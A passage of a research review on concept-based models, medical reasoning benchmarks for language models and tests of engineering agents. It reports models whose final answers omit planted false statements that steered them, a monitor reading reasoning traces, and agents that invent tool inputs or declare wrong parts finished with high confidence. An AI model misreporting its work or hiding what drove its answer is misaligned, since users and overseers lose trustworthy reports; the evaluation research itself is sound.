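(I(detected value; outcome) − I(true value; outcome)) / H(outcome),

where I is the information that one quantity gives about another, H is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and negative results count as zero. Models that pass on only yes-or-no concepts showed almost no leakage. Models that pass on graded values leaked more, and were often more accurate as a result. On the collection with 158 classes and 40 parts, the yes-or-no models named 9% to 10% of objects correctly and the graded models 71% to 75%. The true part labels support only about 12%, so most of the graded models' accuracy evidently came from information that the part names do not cover.

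A simpler check is to exchange components between systems. In June 2026, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five copies of a concept bottleneck model and connected each copy's concept detector to the classifier from another copy. If "red" means the same thing in every copy, the exchange should make little difference. They used images of coloured shapes and varied the weight given to the concept labels in training.

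| Weight on concept labels | Accuracy with own classifier | Accuracy with another copy's classifier | Concept values that match the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

All three versions would score nearly perfectly on an ordinary accuracy test. At the lowest weight, however, the concept values were hardly better than chance, and each copy encoded information in a way that only its own classifier could use. Training one detector with five classifiers at once reduced the problem, raising accuracy after the exchange from 26.1% to 48.6% at a weight of 0.1.

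On bird photographs with full weight on the labels, exchanging separately trained detectors lowered accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. The small drop suggests little leakage, but it doesn't show that the detectors are named correctly. They can all rely on the same wrong part of the image, in which case exchanging them wouldn't affect accuracy.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Labelling concepts is expensive, and nobody knows in advance every concept that a diagnosis will need, so a strict bottleneck discards useful information. In a test with only 22 concepts for 200 bird species, a strict model named 47.6% of birds correctly, while a hybrid model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed values named 73.3% correctly.

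The hybrid detected the named concepts about as well as the strict model, and it stayed more accurate as people supplied corrections. The two models also relied on similar concepts. Of the five most heavily weighted values for each species, they shared 4.3 on average, about as many as two separately trained strict models did.

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections. Large hybrid models had this problem until training also penalised the errors they made when every named concept had its true value.

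The argument is strong where accuracy matters most and the concept list is short. But people who rely on the explanation are worse off, because they see 22 named values and nothing about the other 500. A strict model is wrong more often, but they can trace its whole prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts it as a legitimate concern that leakage can spoil corrections under distribution shift, which hospitals and factories can rarely rule out.

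### A wrong rule

A system can detect every concept correctly and still apply the wrong rule. If irregular shapes and blurred margins nearly always occur together in the training images, a system can reach high accuracy using shape alone. It will then miss a cancer with an oval shape and a blurred margin. In a factory, a rule can become wrong without any change to the software. If a program sets the maximum pore size in pixels and someone moves the camera further away, an oversized pore covers fewer pixels and passes.

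In an experiment in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, researchers trained a model to say whether two digits have an odd sum, but left out all pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The rule "the first digit is odd and the second is even" always gives the right answer on the remaining pairs but fails on the missing ones. A model trained with labels for every digit scored 0.97 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.40 on the missing kind. When the researchers also trained the rule directly on the true digits, the score on the missing kind rose to 0.97.

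### Corrections that make the outcome worse

These errors matter most when a person tries to correct one. Suppose a system calls a lesion malignant if it detects either of two concepts, a blurred margin or an irregular shape. A lesion has a blurred margin and a regular shape, (1, 0), but the system detects a sharp margin and an irregular shape, (0, 1). Both values are wrong, but the verdict is still right because either concept is enough to produce it.

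| Concepts corrected | Values used | Sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 1 | Malignant (right) |
| Margin only | (1, 1) | 2 | Malignant (right) |
| Shape only | (0, 0) | 0 | Benign (missed cancer) |
| Both | (1, 0) | 1 | Malignant (right) |

If a radiologist notices and corrects only the mistake about the shape, the system will change its correct answer and miss the cancer. The same can happen with a weld if the system mistakes a crack for a lack of fusion. An inspector who sees that the fusion is complete and removes that finding will pass a cracked weld.

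In ConVAD's tests, correcting concepts improved defect detection in most product categories but worsened it for transistors and toothbrushes. Stropeni and colleagues attribute the decline to the short concept lists for those two products, which give each corrected value too much influence.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, published a formal definition in October 2026. Let R(S) be the average loss over all cases after someone gives the concepts in a set S their true values and leaves the others as detected. The intervention harm of S is

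R(S) − R(∅),

where R(∅) is the average loss with no corrections. Correcting S is harmful if this number is positive. The harm is partial if S leaves out some concepts, which is the usual situation, since few users will check dozens of values. Because the definition uses an average, a correction that causes one missed cancer does not count as harmful if it helps enough other patients.

Espinosa Zarlenga, who is also one of Verghese's co-authors, had proposed two conditions for harmless leakage. Sufficiency means that the unnamed values contain all the information about the outcome that the named concepts lack. Localisation means that the information about each named concept is in that concept's own value. Verghese's group proved that corrections can do unlimited harm even when a system meets these conditions almost perfectly. For any error rate p below one half and any positive number n,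 they construct a system with these properties:

- the detected concept is wrong with probability p;
- localisation holds exactly;
- sufficiency fails only by −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which shrinks to zero as p does;
- correcting the concept raises the average squared error by at least n × p.

In this construction, the outcome is Y = C + bU, where C is the named concept, U is an unnamed factor, and both are 0 or 1. The system also has an unnamed value, Z, which records whether U differs from the detected concept. The predictor computes U by combining Z with the concept's value.

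When b = 10, C = 1 and U = 1, the true outcome is 11. If the detector wrongly reports C = 0, Z records "different". The predictor correctly infers that U = 1 and predicts 10, which is off by 1. If someone then corrects C to 1, Z still records "different", so the predictor infers that U = 0 and predicts 1, which is off by 10. If the detector is wrong in 1% of cases, correcting its errors raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1.

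The theorem shows that such harm is possible, but not that it is common. It also contradicts the earlier paper less than it may seem to, because Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that the two conditions alone do not make a model correctable, since that depends on how the predictor uses its inputs.

As a remedy, Verghese and colleagues propose adding two penalties to training. The first penalises errors that the model makes when every concept has its true value. The second penalises any rise in loss when one more concept is corrected after a random set has been corrected. They tested the remedy on bird classification, using 80 lists of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. With the first penalty alone, 91.2% of the orders reached a point where the average loss was higher than with no corrections. Adding the second penalty cut this to 51.4% and reduced the largest partial harm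 from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 78.1%.

### The correction audit

A model can show low harm even if corrections do not improve its predictions. A model that did not respond to corrections would have zero harm. A model can also show less harm than another because its initial predictions are worse. For example, if a correction raises one model's loss from 0.50 to 0.52 and lowers another's from 0.60 to 0.59, the first has a harm of 0.02 and the second has none, even though the second model's loss is higher both before and after the correction.

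In November 2026, Lai and colleagues published an audit designed to detect both effects. For each correction of each case, they record whether the loss rises or falls. Harm is the average of the rises and useful gain is the average of the falls, so that

loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain.

Loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so a rise of 0.01 means this probability is about 1% lower in relative terms.

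They applied the audit to three sources of breast-ultrasound images, one private and two public. Two specialists with eight and nine years' experience labelled six concepts in the BUS-BRA images, and a third with 16 years' experience settled disagreements. They then compared two ways of training a model to accept corrections. One minimises the average loss over the possible corrections of each image, and the other minimises the loss after the worst correction. They trained both models on each source, each pair of sources and all three together, and tested them on each source. The seven training sets and three test sources gave 21 comparisons. To isolate the response to corrections, they gave both models the same uncorrected prediction, taken from the average-case model. They then tried all 62 ways of correcting some but not all of the six concepts.

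Worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, but in each one it reduced useful gain by more than it reduced harm. The table shows the three comparisons in which the model was trained and tested on a single source.

| Source | Harm removed | Useful gain lost | Resulting rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private set | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| BUSI647 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.039 | 0.073 | 0.034 |

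Loss rose in all 21 comparisons, by 0.009 to 0.179. At the upper end, the right diagnosis got a probability about 16% lower. In a separate analysis, choosing the model with the lowest harm meant choosing the less helpful one on all three sources. The chosen models corrected fewer wrong diagnoses, by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points of all cases.

The 21 results are not fully independent because they share images and models. The concept detectors were weak, and worst-case training did net harm only where they performed poorly, so better detectors might change the result. On a reserved group of 146 BUS-BRA cases, the loss also rose by 0.008, but the 95% interval ran from −0.001 to 0.021, which includes zero. The shared starting point also matters, because worst-case training did better in one BUS-BRA comparison that used the worst-case model's starting prediction instead. The researchers entered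 the experts' labels automatically, so the results don't show what radiologists would choose to correct, though a 705-person study has tested concept models with real users.

None of the ultrasound comparisons used the penalty from Verghese and colleagues. Lai's group tested it on bird data and reproduced its main result, with lower partial harm for all 80 concept lists and almost unchanged accuracy. But the loss was also higher with the penalty for all 80 lists, before, during and after correction. On average, the starting loss rose by 0.0111 and the loss at the most harmful point rose by 0.0069. Harm is the difference between these two losses, so it fell by 0.0042 even though the predictions became worse at both points. After Lai's group recalibrated the models' probabilities, the rise in loss was only about 0.005.

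Lai's group matched the penalised model's largest partial harm with a much simpler change. They took a model trained without the penalty and shrank its response to each correction to about an eighth of its normal size. This model also had a lower loss throughout than the penalised one. Milder penalties did better than the one Verghese's group had used. At 1% and 3% of its strength, they achieved 10% and 28% of its reduction in harm without raising the loss of partly corrected predictions.

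Alshami and colleagues offer a quicker estimate, an "intervention risk" score that adds leakage, poor localisation and overlap between concepts, weighted equally by convention. The score can help a developer decide which models to examine first, but it cannot replace an audit of actual corrections because it does not measure what happens when someone corrects a concept.

### Tests to run before release

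A developer needs a set of images that experts have labelled, that come from the place where people will use the system, and that played no part in training. With those, the developer should:

1. Train a simple predictor on the true concept values and compare it with an ordinary network that uses the whole image. A large gap means that the list lacks something important.
2. Score each concept separately, alongside the score for always guessing its most common value. An average over all concepts can hide one that the system cannot detect.
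3. List the combinations of concepts in the training data and test the system on the rare and missing ones, such as a contaminated sheet with a sound tool. If the outcome cannot distinguish two concepts, training needs labelled examples of each.
4. Change one concept at a time, for instance by photographing the same sheet before and after cleaning, and check that only the matching value changes.
5. Exchange detectors and classifiers between separately trained copies. A large fall in accuracy suggests leakage or unreliable detection, and comparing each detector with the expert labels helps to tell them apart.
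6. Feed true concept values into the rule and compare its outcomes with expert decisions. Then shuffle the values among the concept names. In the bird models of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, shuffling cut accuracy from at least 98% to 0.5%, which confirmed that the classifier used the identity of the concepts and not just how many were present.
7. Apply the same partial corrections to every candidate model, in the orders that users are likely to follow. Report harm, useful gain, and the loss before and after. Include an existing model with its responses scaled down until its harm matches the new one's, and fix the criteria for choosing between them in advance, as Lai and colleagues recommend. Log loss treats a missed cancer and a false alarm alike, so the developer should also count how many of each the corrections create and remove.

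## Bench tests of medical reasoning in language models

Most bench tests of medical reasoning give a language model a written case and compare its diagnosis or advice with the judgement of experts, because a model that answers in free text has no list of concepts for a tester to check one by one. Good models now do as well as physicians or better on complete, well-prepared cases, but they do worse when testers leave out facts or add false ones.

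### A reasoning model compared with physicians

The strongest favourable result appeared in *Science*. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1, with hundreds of physicians in six experiments. Both models are old by late-2026 standards. The first version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, came out in December 2024.

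Five of the experiments used prepared cases. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview listed the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time and ranked it first 52% of the time. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using ordinary reference sources and 41% for physicians who could use GPT-4. On six other diagnostic cases, the model's median score was 97% and the physicians' was 74%, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

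The sixth experiment used the records of 76 real patients from an emergency department in Boston. The o1 model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from a model, and they could rarely tell. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

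| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. It succeeded with 51 of the 76 patients at that stage, while the physicians succeeded with 42 and 38. The two scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time, so the exact figures depend partly on the scorer.

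The result was less impressive for "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor must consider even when they are unlikely. In a set of simulated patient visits, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of them, but in a quarter of the cases it listed 62% or fewer. This was not significantly better than GPT-4, senior physicians or trainees, though each group gave at most 18 answers, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. On the same visits, however, the model got a perfect mark for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians.

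Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept. Emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them, and diagnosis is only part of those decisions.

### Scoring advice by the harm it could cause

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, scored potential harm directly. The latest version of their benchmark covers models tested up to June 2026. Its 100 base cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. Specialists chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history, making 1,100 tasks including the originals.

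The scoring looks at individual actions. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for every case, and the researchers condensed 17,278 proposals into 4,249 options, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option from 1 to 9:

- 7 to 9 means that the doctor should do it, so leaving it out is an error of omission;
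- 4 to 6 means that the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain, and no harm counts either way;
- 1 to 3 means that the doctor should not do it, so recommending it is an error of commission.

Ratings further from 5 mean more serious harm. Leaving out an action rated 9, or recommending one rated 1, counts as potentially severe only if all three physicians gave the action that rating.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction after an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the weaker answer, which was to go ahead with a slower infusion and protective drugs.

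Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent language models and four specialised clinical tools. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no advice by this measure. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

That share partly reflects the strict scoring. A language model graded the answers, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. But it often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being reminded. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing systems, but they do not estimate how many patients would come to harm.

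The specialised tools search medical articles or guidelines and base their answers on what they find. As a group they did better than the four best general models, and they did not differ significantly from one another. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which general models did better. Gemini answered 97.4% of licensing-exam questions correctly, against 89.6% for the specialised tool OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate's. In realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and the two tools just over 60%. The two studies set different tasks and tested different versions, so neither shows whether specialised tools are safer in general. In the NOHARM tests, asking for a complete answer improved the general models' results and worsened those of the specialised tools.

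Wu and colleagues also let models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google review each other's answers. Review by a different model raised the overall score by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review, which suggests that the models' errors overlap only partly. The gain depended on a strong model being the final reviewer, and a poorly arranged group could do worse than its best model alone.

### Missing information

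The cases in most tests contain everything needed for the diagnosis. In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) varied how much information the cases contained. They simulated 1,000 consultations with headache patients, spread equally over 33 diagnoses, each including 20% to 100% of a standard set of 40 clinical details. They then asked GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini for possible diagnoses, tests, treatment and follow-up.

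With complete histories, GPT-5.2 listed the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time and GPT-5-mini 84.9%. With only 20% of the details, both models still listed migraine every time, but they listed subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) and meningitis in at most half of the cases.

A careful doctor with less information about a patient will consider more possibilities and put off some decisions. GPT-5.2 listed an average of 5.3 diagnoses whether it had all the details or a fifth of them. For each test, the models could answer that it was not yet appropriate to decide. GPT-5.2 gave this answer 5.2% of the time with full histories and 13.8% with the sparsest ones, compared with 3.5% and 7.2% for GPT-5-mini.

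Some of the resulting advice was dangerous. A lumbar puncture, which takes fluid from around the spinal cord, can reveal a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Whether a patient needs the test depends partly on whether 12 hours have passed since the headache began. When histories were incomplete, both models advised against every essential lumbar puncture in these patients. In emergencies that threatened life or sight, GPT-5-mini recommended self-care or routine follow-up in up to 54.8% of cases. The odds of an unsafe triage decision by GPT-5.2 were about three times as high for women as for men.

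The models received a finished transcript and could not question the patient, so the test shows whether they identified missing information, but not how well they would interview one. Emergencies were also much more common in the test than among ordinary headache patients, so the percentages do not apply to a clinic.

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* that such results arise because training teaches a model to continue the most probable text, whereas safe triage depends on dangers that the patient has not mentioned. The lead authors work at Atman Labs, a company in this field, and they have not tested this explanation in an experiment. Researchers at Mass General Brigham found the same pattern when they gave 21 models cases in stages. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that the models were weakest at the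 start, when they had little information, and that newer models generally did better. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the top overall score of 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash came last with 64%.

### False information

Real records also contain errors. A wrong diagnosis can be copied from one note to the next until it looks like established history. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) introduced MedMisBench, a set of 10,932 medical questions with false statements that support wrong answers. Across 11 model configurations, adding such a statement cut average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. False statements that read like formal rules reduced accuracy the most.

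In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used 8,627 of these questions to compare two kinds of false statement: an invented clinical claim in favour of a wrong option, and a simple assertion that the wrong option was correct. They added one such sentence to each question and counted how often the model chose that option.

| Model | Invented evidence | Bare assertion |
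|---|---|---|
| R1-14B (small, open) | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b (large, open) | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The more capable models resisted better, but even GPT-5.4 followed the bare assertion about half the time. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often than usual when the assertion was attributed to an authority, but only 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient. Some deference to specialists is sensible because they are usually right, but this deference also makes a copied error in a hospital record hard to overcome.

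### Whether the written steps show how an answer was reached

A doctor could discount a bad influence on a model's answer if the model mentioned it, so Linzmayer and Elhadad checked, for 1,153 questions, whether the models' text mentioned the added sentence. They looked separately at the final response and at the reasoning trace, the longer text a model produces before responding. Only the two open models show their full trace, as OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's.

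The traces left out the added sentence in 2% to 19% of cases, but the final responses left out the bare assertion in 73% of cases for R1-14B, 93% for gpt-oss-120b and 87% for GPT-5.4. The final responses mentioned invented evidence more often than the bare assertion. GPT-5.4 had adopted the wrong answer in 61% of the responses that left the assertion out, so leaving it out does not show that the model ignored it.

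The added sentence can also influence a trace that never refers to it. To measure this, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces in which R1-14B reached the planted answer. They cut each trace off at a series of points, attached the part before each cut to the original question without the false sentence, and had the model finish the reasoning 30 times. If the model still tended towards the planted answer, the partial trace must have been steering it. With invented evidence, the chance of the planted answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace. With a bare assertion, it reached 50% about 70% of the way through, although this could partly reflect how late the model normally settles on an answer.

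A model's written steps are therefore useful but incomplete evidence of how it reached its answer, and the short explanation that most users see is much weaker evidence than the full trace. A second language model used as an automatic monitor caught 78% of the corrupted decisions by reading gpt-oss-120b's traces, but no more than 32% by reading any model's final responses, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

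### A clinician's own opinion

Doctors often include their own view when they consult a model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this on 21 variants of eight models, using 61 published cases. Each model first received the case alone, then the case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

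The models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when the clinician's list contained it, though some of this gain probably came from copying. They included it 5.4 points less often when the list lacked it.

This weakness is much smaller in newer models. A misleading opinion lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points. It lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points with reasoning switched off and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings, and it made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Pro's score.

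The misleading clinician also proposed harmful next steps, which experts had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting 11.1%. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and found that the harmful steps often varied from run to run. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average repetition rate for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%.

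### Noise and ambiguity

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, on multiple-choice questions with altered answer options. Adding plausible wrong options lowered accuracy. The researchers then replaced the right answer with "None of the above". On complex real cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose this option about half the time and a wrong diagnosis the other half. When the replacement was "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it only 25% of the time, and when it was "I need assistance", only 20%.

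The wording may explain part of that drop, because a model that has correctly ruled out every option in a sense knows the answer. But choosing a wrong diagnosis is a mistake under any of the three wordings. The situation is also realistic, since a patient might ask whether a pain is indigestion or a pulled muscle when it is a heart attack.

Prompting for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. It lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 10% to 13% on the three question sets when there were three wrong options. On the journal cases, 10 of the 17 models did worse with it.

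Details that should not matter can also change a model's answer. In the NOHARM tests, every model did worse on the altered versions of the cases, although the specialised tools declined less than the general models. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes MedGuard, a benchmark of 1,000 questions that researchers put to 16 models. Some questions changed only the patient's sex, race or ethnicity and asked for a prediction of mortality or healthcare costs. On a scale where 1 means that race never changed the prediction, the models averaged 0.11 and none exceeded 0.5. A changed prediction is not always a mistake, because death rates differ between groups, but a doctor would want to know that race had affected it.

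### Unequal costs of error

Some older models did not adjust their decisions correctly when told how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked four older open models to label 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. The prompts gave the relative severity of a miss and a false alarm, with ratios from 20:1 to 1:20. By the formula for the action threshold, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, anyone with a risk above 1/21, or 4.8%, should be labelled high risk. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 95.2%.

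Raising the penalty for a miss should therefore produce more "high" labels, and raising the penalty for a false alarm should produce fewer. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording did this consistently. In many of the others, a larger number pushed the labels in the same direction regardless of which error it described. The models did contain the necessary information, since the researchers could recover each patient's risk from the models' internal activity about as accurately as standard statistical methods predict it. The models were from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current models.

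### Results for models of late 2026

Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* includes much newer models and deducts 7 points for missing a serious case and 1 for escalating a harmless one. This weighting implies that a model should escalate whenever the risk exceeds 12.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 73.5, though its lead over Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro was within the margin of error. Escalating every patient and naming the right danger each time would score 42.7. The best models score considerably higher than that, so they can tell many harmless cases from serious ones.

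Doximity, which offers a clinical AI tool, has since reported that its tool did better on NOHARM than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. This is consistent with the advantage of specialised tools in the NOHARM researchers' own results, but Doximity has an obvious interest in the outcome.

There is therefore good evidence that models have become better at resisting a clinician's wrong opinion, and encouraging evidence that they have become better at weighing serious against harmless cases. The evidence is weaker that they have become better at recognising when information is missing. GPT-5.2 did poorly on this in both the headache test and the test with the right answer removed, but we can infer little from those results about the stronger models released since.

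### Limits of bench tests

Even a large benchmark contains too few cases to rule out rare errors. The 1,100 tasks in NOHARM are 11 versions each of 100 cases, and results for versions of the same case are correlated at 0.5 to 0.85. By the formula for effective votes among similar judges, 11 versions are worth 11/(1 + 10 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent cases at a correlation of 0.5, and 1.2 at 0.85. The whole benchmark is therefore worth roughly 116 to 183 independent cases. By the rule of three, a model that made no severe errors on it could still make them in up to about 1.6% to 2.6% of similar consultations.

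Average scores also hide rare failures. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 690 difficult scenarios. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario. GPT-5 had almost the same average, 0.979, and never scored below 0.53. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, which sells medical AI.

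The cases also differ from ordinary practice. NOHARM uses written questions from doctors about puzzling but mostly non-urgent problems, so its results may not apply to hospital wards or routine visits. Simulated patients have only the symptoms and habits of speech that their designers thought of. Sivanathan and colleagues propose checking whether a model's results with simulated patients predict its results with real ones before relying on such a test.

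Bench tests also leave out the people who use the advice. In a study of 1,298 members of the public, models identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. In NOHARM's randomised trial of 101 physicians, doctors also left useful AI recommendations out of their plans. Doctors can correct a model's mistakes too, so care may be better or worse than one would expect from a system's bench score.

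Few studies so far have followed real patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most comparisons of AI with physicians rely on simulated or structured cases and do not establish safety in real care. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 519 evaluations published up to early 2024, 5% of which used data from real patient care. A later review of 4,609 studies up to late 2025 found 19 prospective randomised trials that used real-world data.

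## Bench tests of AI agents in manufacturing and engineering

Medical bench tests mostly rely on experts to judge what advice was right. In engineering, a program can often compute the right answer or measure the part an agent designed, which exposes errors that an expert reader might miss. These checks only help if they cover what matters and someone runs them before using the agent's work.

### Agents that query weld-monitoring software

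Ajenifujah and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and General Motors, published their test of welding agents in November 2026. Their ultrasonic welding machine vibrates about 20,000 times a second. Contamination on the metal weakens the joint, and the tool wears with use, but both are hard to see on the factory floor, so the researchers infer them from four sensors. These record the vibrating tool's power and displacement, the acoustic emission (high-frequency waves travelling through the metal) and the audible sound.

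Software condenses each one-second recording into 624 numbers. One small neural network uses these numbers to label the welding tool as new, worn or damaged, and another uses them to label the metal surface as clean, polished or contaminated. The agent had to call one software tool to load a weld cycle and then call others that reported on the most recently loaded cycle.

It had to answer five questions about the same eight cycles and one about a pair:

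- Which cycle has the highest probability of a worn tool?
- Which is the first cycle whose tool is not new?
- For how many cycles is the tool classifier less than 99% confident?
- Which cycle has the largest average displacement signal?
- For which cycle is the surface classifier most confident?
- Which sensor differs most between the two cycles?

A short script computed the correct answers from the same classifiers and sensor data, and an agent's answer counted as right only if it matched exactly. Six models answered each question three times in July 2026. The three Anthropic models each got all 18 answers right. Of the three OpenAI models, o4-mini got 17 right, GPT-4.1 mini got 12 and GPT-4.1 got 7 (39%).

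The researchers then repeated the four questions that had caused most of the failures and recorded every tool call and the value it returned. Of 72 attempts, 15 failed. In ten of the failures, the agent never fetched the value that decided the answer. In four, it fetched that value but named a different cycle, and in one, it invented inputs for a tool.

In the most common pattern, which accounted for nine of the 15 failures, the agent loaded all eight cycles before reading any and then answered with the first cycle on the list. GPT-4.1 made this mistake in all three of its attempts to find the first cycle whose tool was not new. It loaded the eight cycles in a row and then called the classifier once, so the result covered only the last one loaded. It answered with cycle 12798, the first on the list, when the right answer was 12891.

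While looking for the largest displacement signal, o4-mini passed made-up sensor values to the summary tool in seven of eight calls, although the tool takes no inputs. The software rejected those calls with an error message, so o4-mini had a real reading for only one cycle, but it still named a cycle as having the largest signal.

In October 2026, GPT-4.1 got 60 of 60 attempts right when the researchers changed the interface to allow only one tool call per turn, compared with 25 of 60 under the default setting. Its 39% score therefore reflected the interface as well as the model.

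Perfect scores were also less reliable than they looked. When the researchers reworded three of the questions in nine ways each, Opus 4.7 got 72 of 81 attempts right. All nine errors were on the worn-tool question, where several cycles had probabilities of almost exactly 1 and the instructions were to break ties by list order. Opus passed over the expected cycle because of a difference in probability of about three billionths.

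All 15 audited failures were errors in how the agent used its tools, but the test could not have detected any other kind because the classifiers' own output was the answer key. A perfect score means that the agent fetched and combined those outputs faithfully, even if they were wrong. On welds made under a condition absent from its training data, the tool classifier was right 92.2% of the time and the surface classifier only 56.8%, compared with about 33% for guessing. If errors were independent, the tool classifier would label all eight cycles in a batch correctly 52% of the time, and the surface classifier 1% of the time.

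### Parts that the agent calls finished

In computer-aided design (CAD), an agent can write a program that builds a three-dimensional model of a part, and geometry software can then measure the model exactly. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, November 2026) uses these measurements to count silent failures, here meaning valid solids that the agent declares finished although they miss at least one requirement.

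The 13 tasks include flanges, washers, stepped shafts and brackets, with 122 checks on dimensions, hole positions, volume and other properties. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) attempted every task three times under each of three arrangements, for a total of 156 attempts per arrangement.

| Arrangement | Valid parts declared finished | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
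| One attempt without measurements | 120 | 22 (18.3%) |
| Agent must see measurements of its final version first | 126 | 5 (4.0%) |
| Separate checker reads the measurements | 89 | 4 (4.5%) |

In the second arrangement, the software ran each version of the code and returned the part's dimensions, but did not give the agent the tolerances or a pass/fail result. In the third, the same model acted as planner, coder and checker. This made the system more cautious but not more capable. The checker held back 11 correct parts, and the system produced a correct part in 61.5% of attempts, compared with 64.1% for a single attempt and 77.6% for the second arrangement.

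Giving the agent measurements was not enough by itself. Rodrigues and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent received the same measurements but could change its code and declare the new version finished without measuring it. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14 in 156 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.056). But only 68% of the work the agent declared finished was correct, compared with 96% when it had to measure first, and chance does not plausibly explain that difference. Two of the four models ran the looser version three months after the stricter one, which may have affected the results.

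Stronger models made fewer silent failures even without measuring. In single attempts, 37% of DeepSeek's valid finished parts were wrong, as were 31% of Haiku's, 10% of Sonnet's and 8% of Qwen's. The agents' stated confidence was little help in spotting silent failures, because it averaged 93% for them.

A measurement also has to cover the right property. Haiku designed an 8 mm plate with four holes that went only 5 mm deep. The researchers' first checks did not include hole depth, so the plate passed. When they tightened the checks and regraded 519 attempts, 18 passes became failures, 17 of them silent failures.

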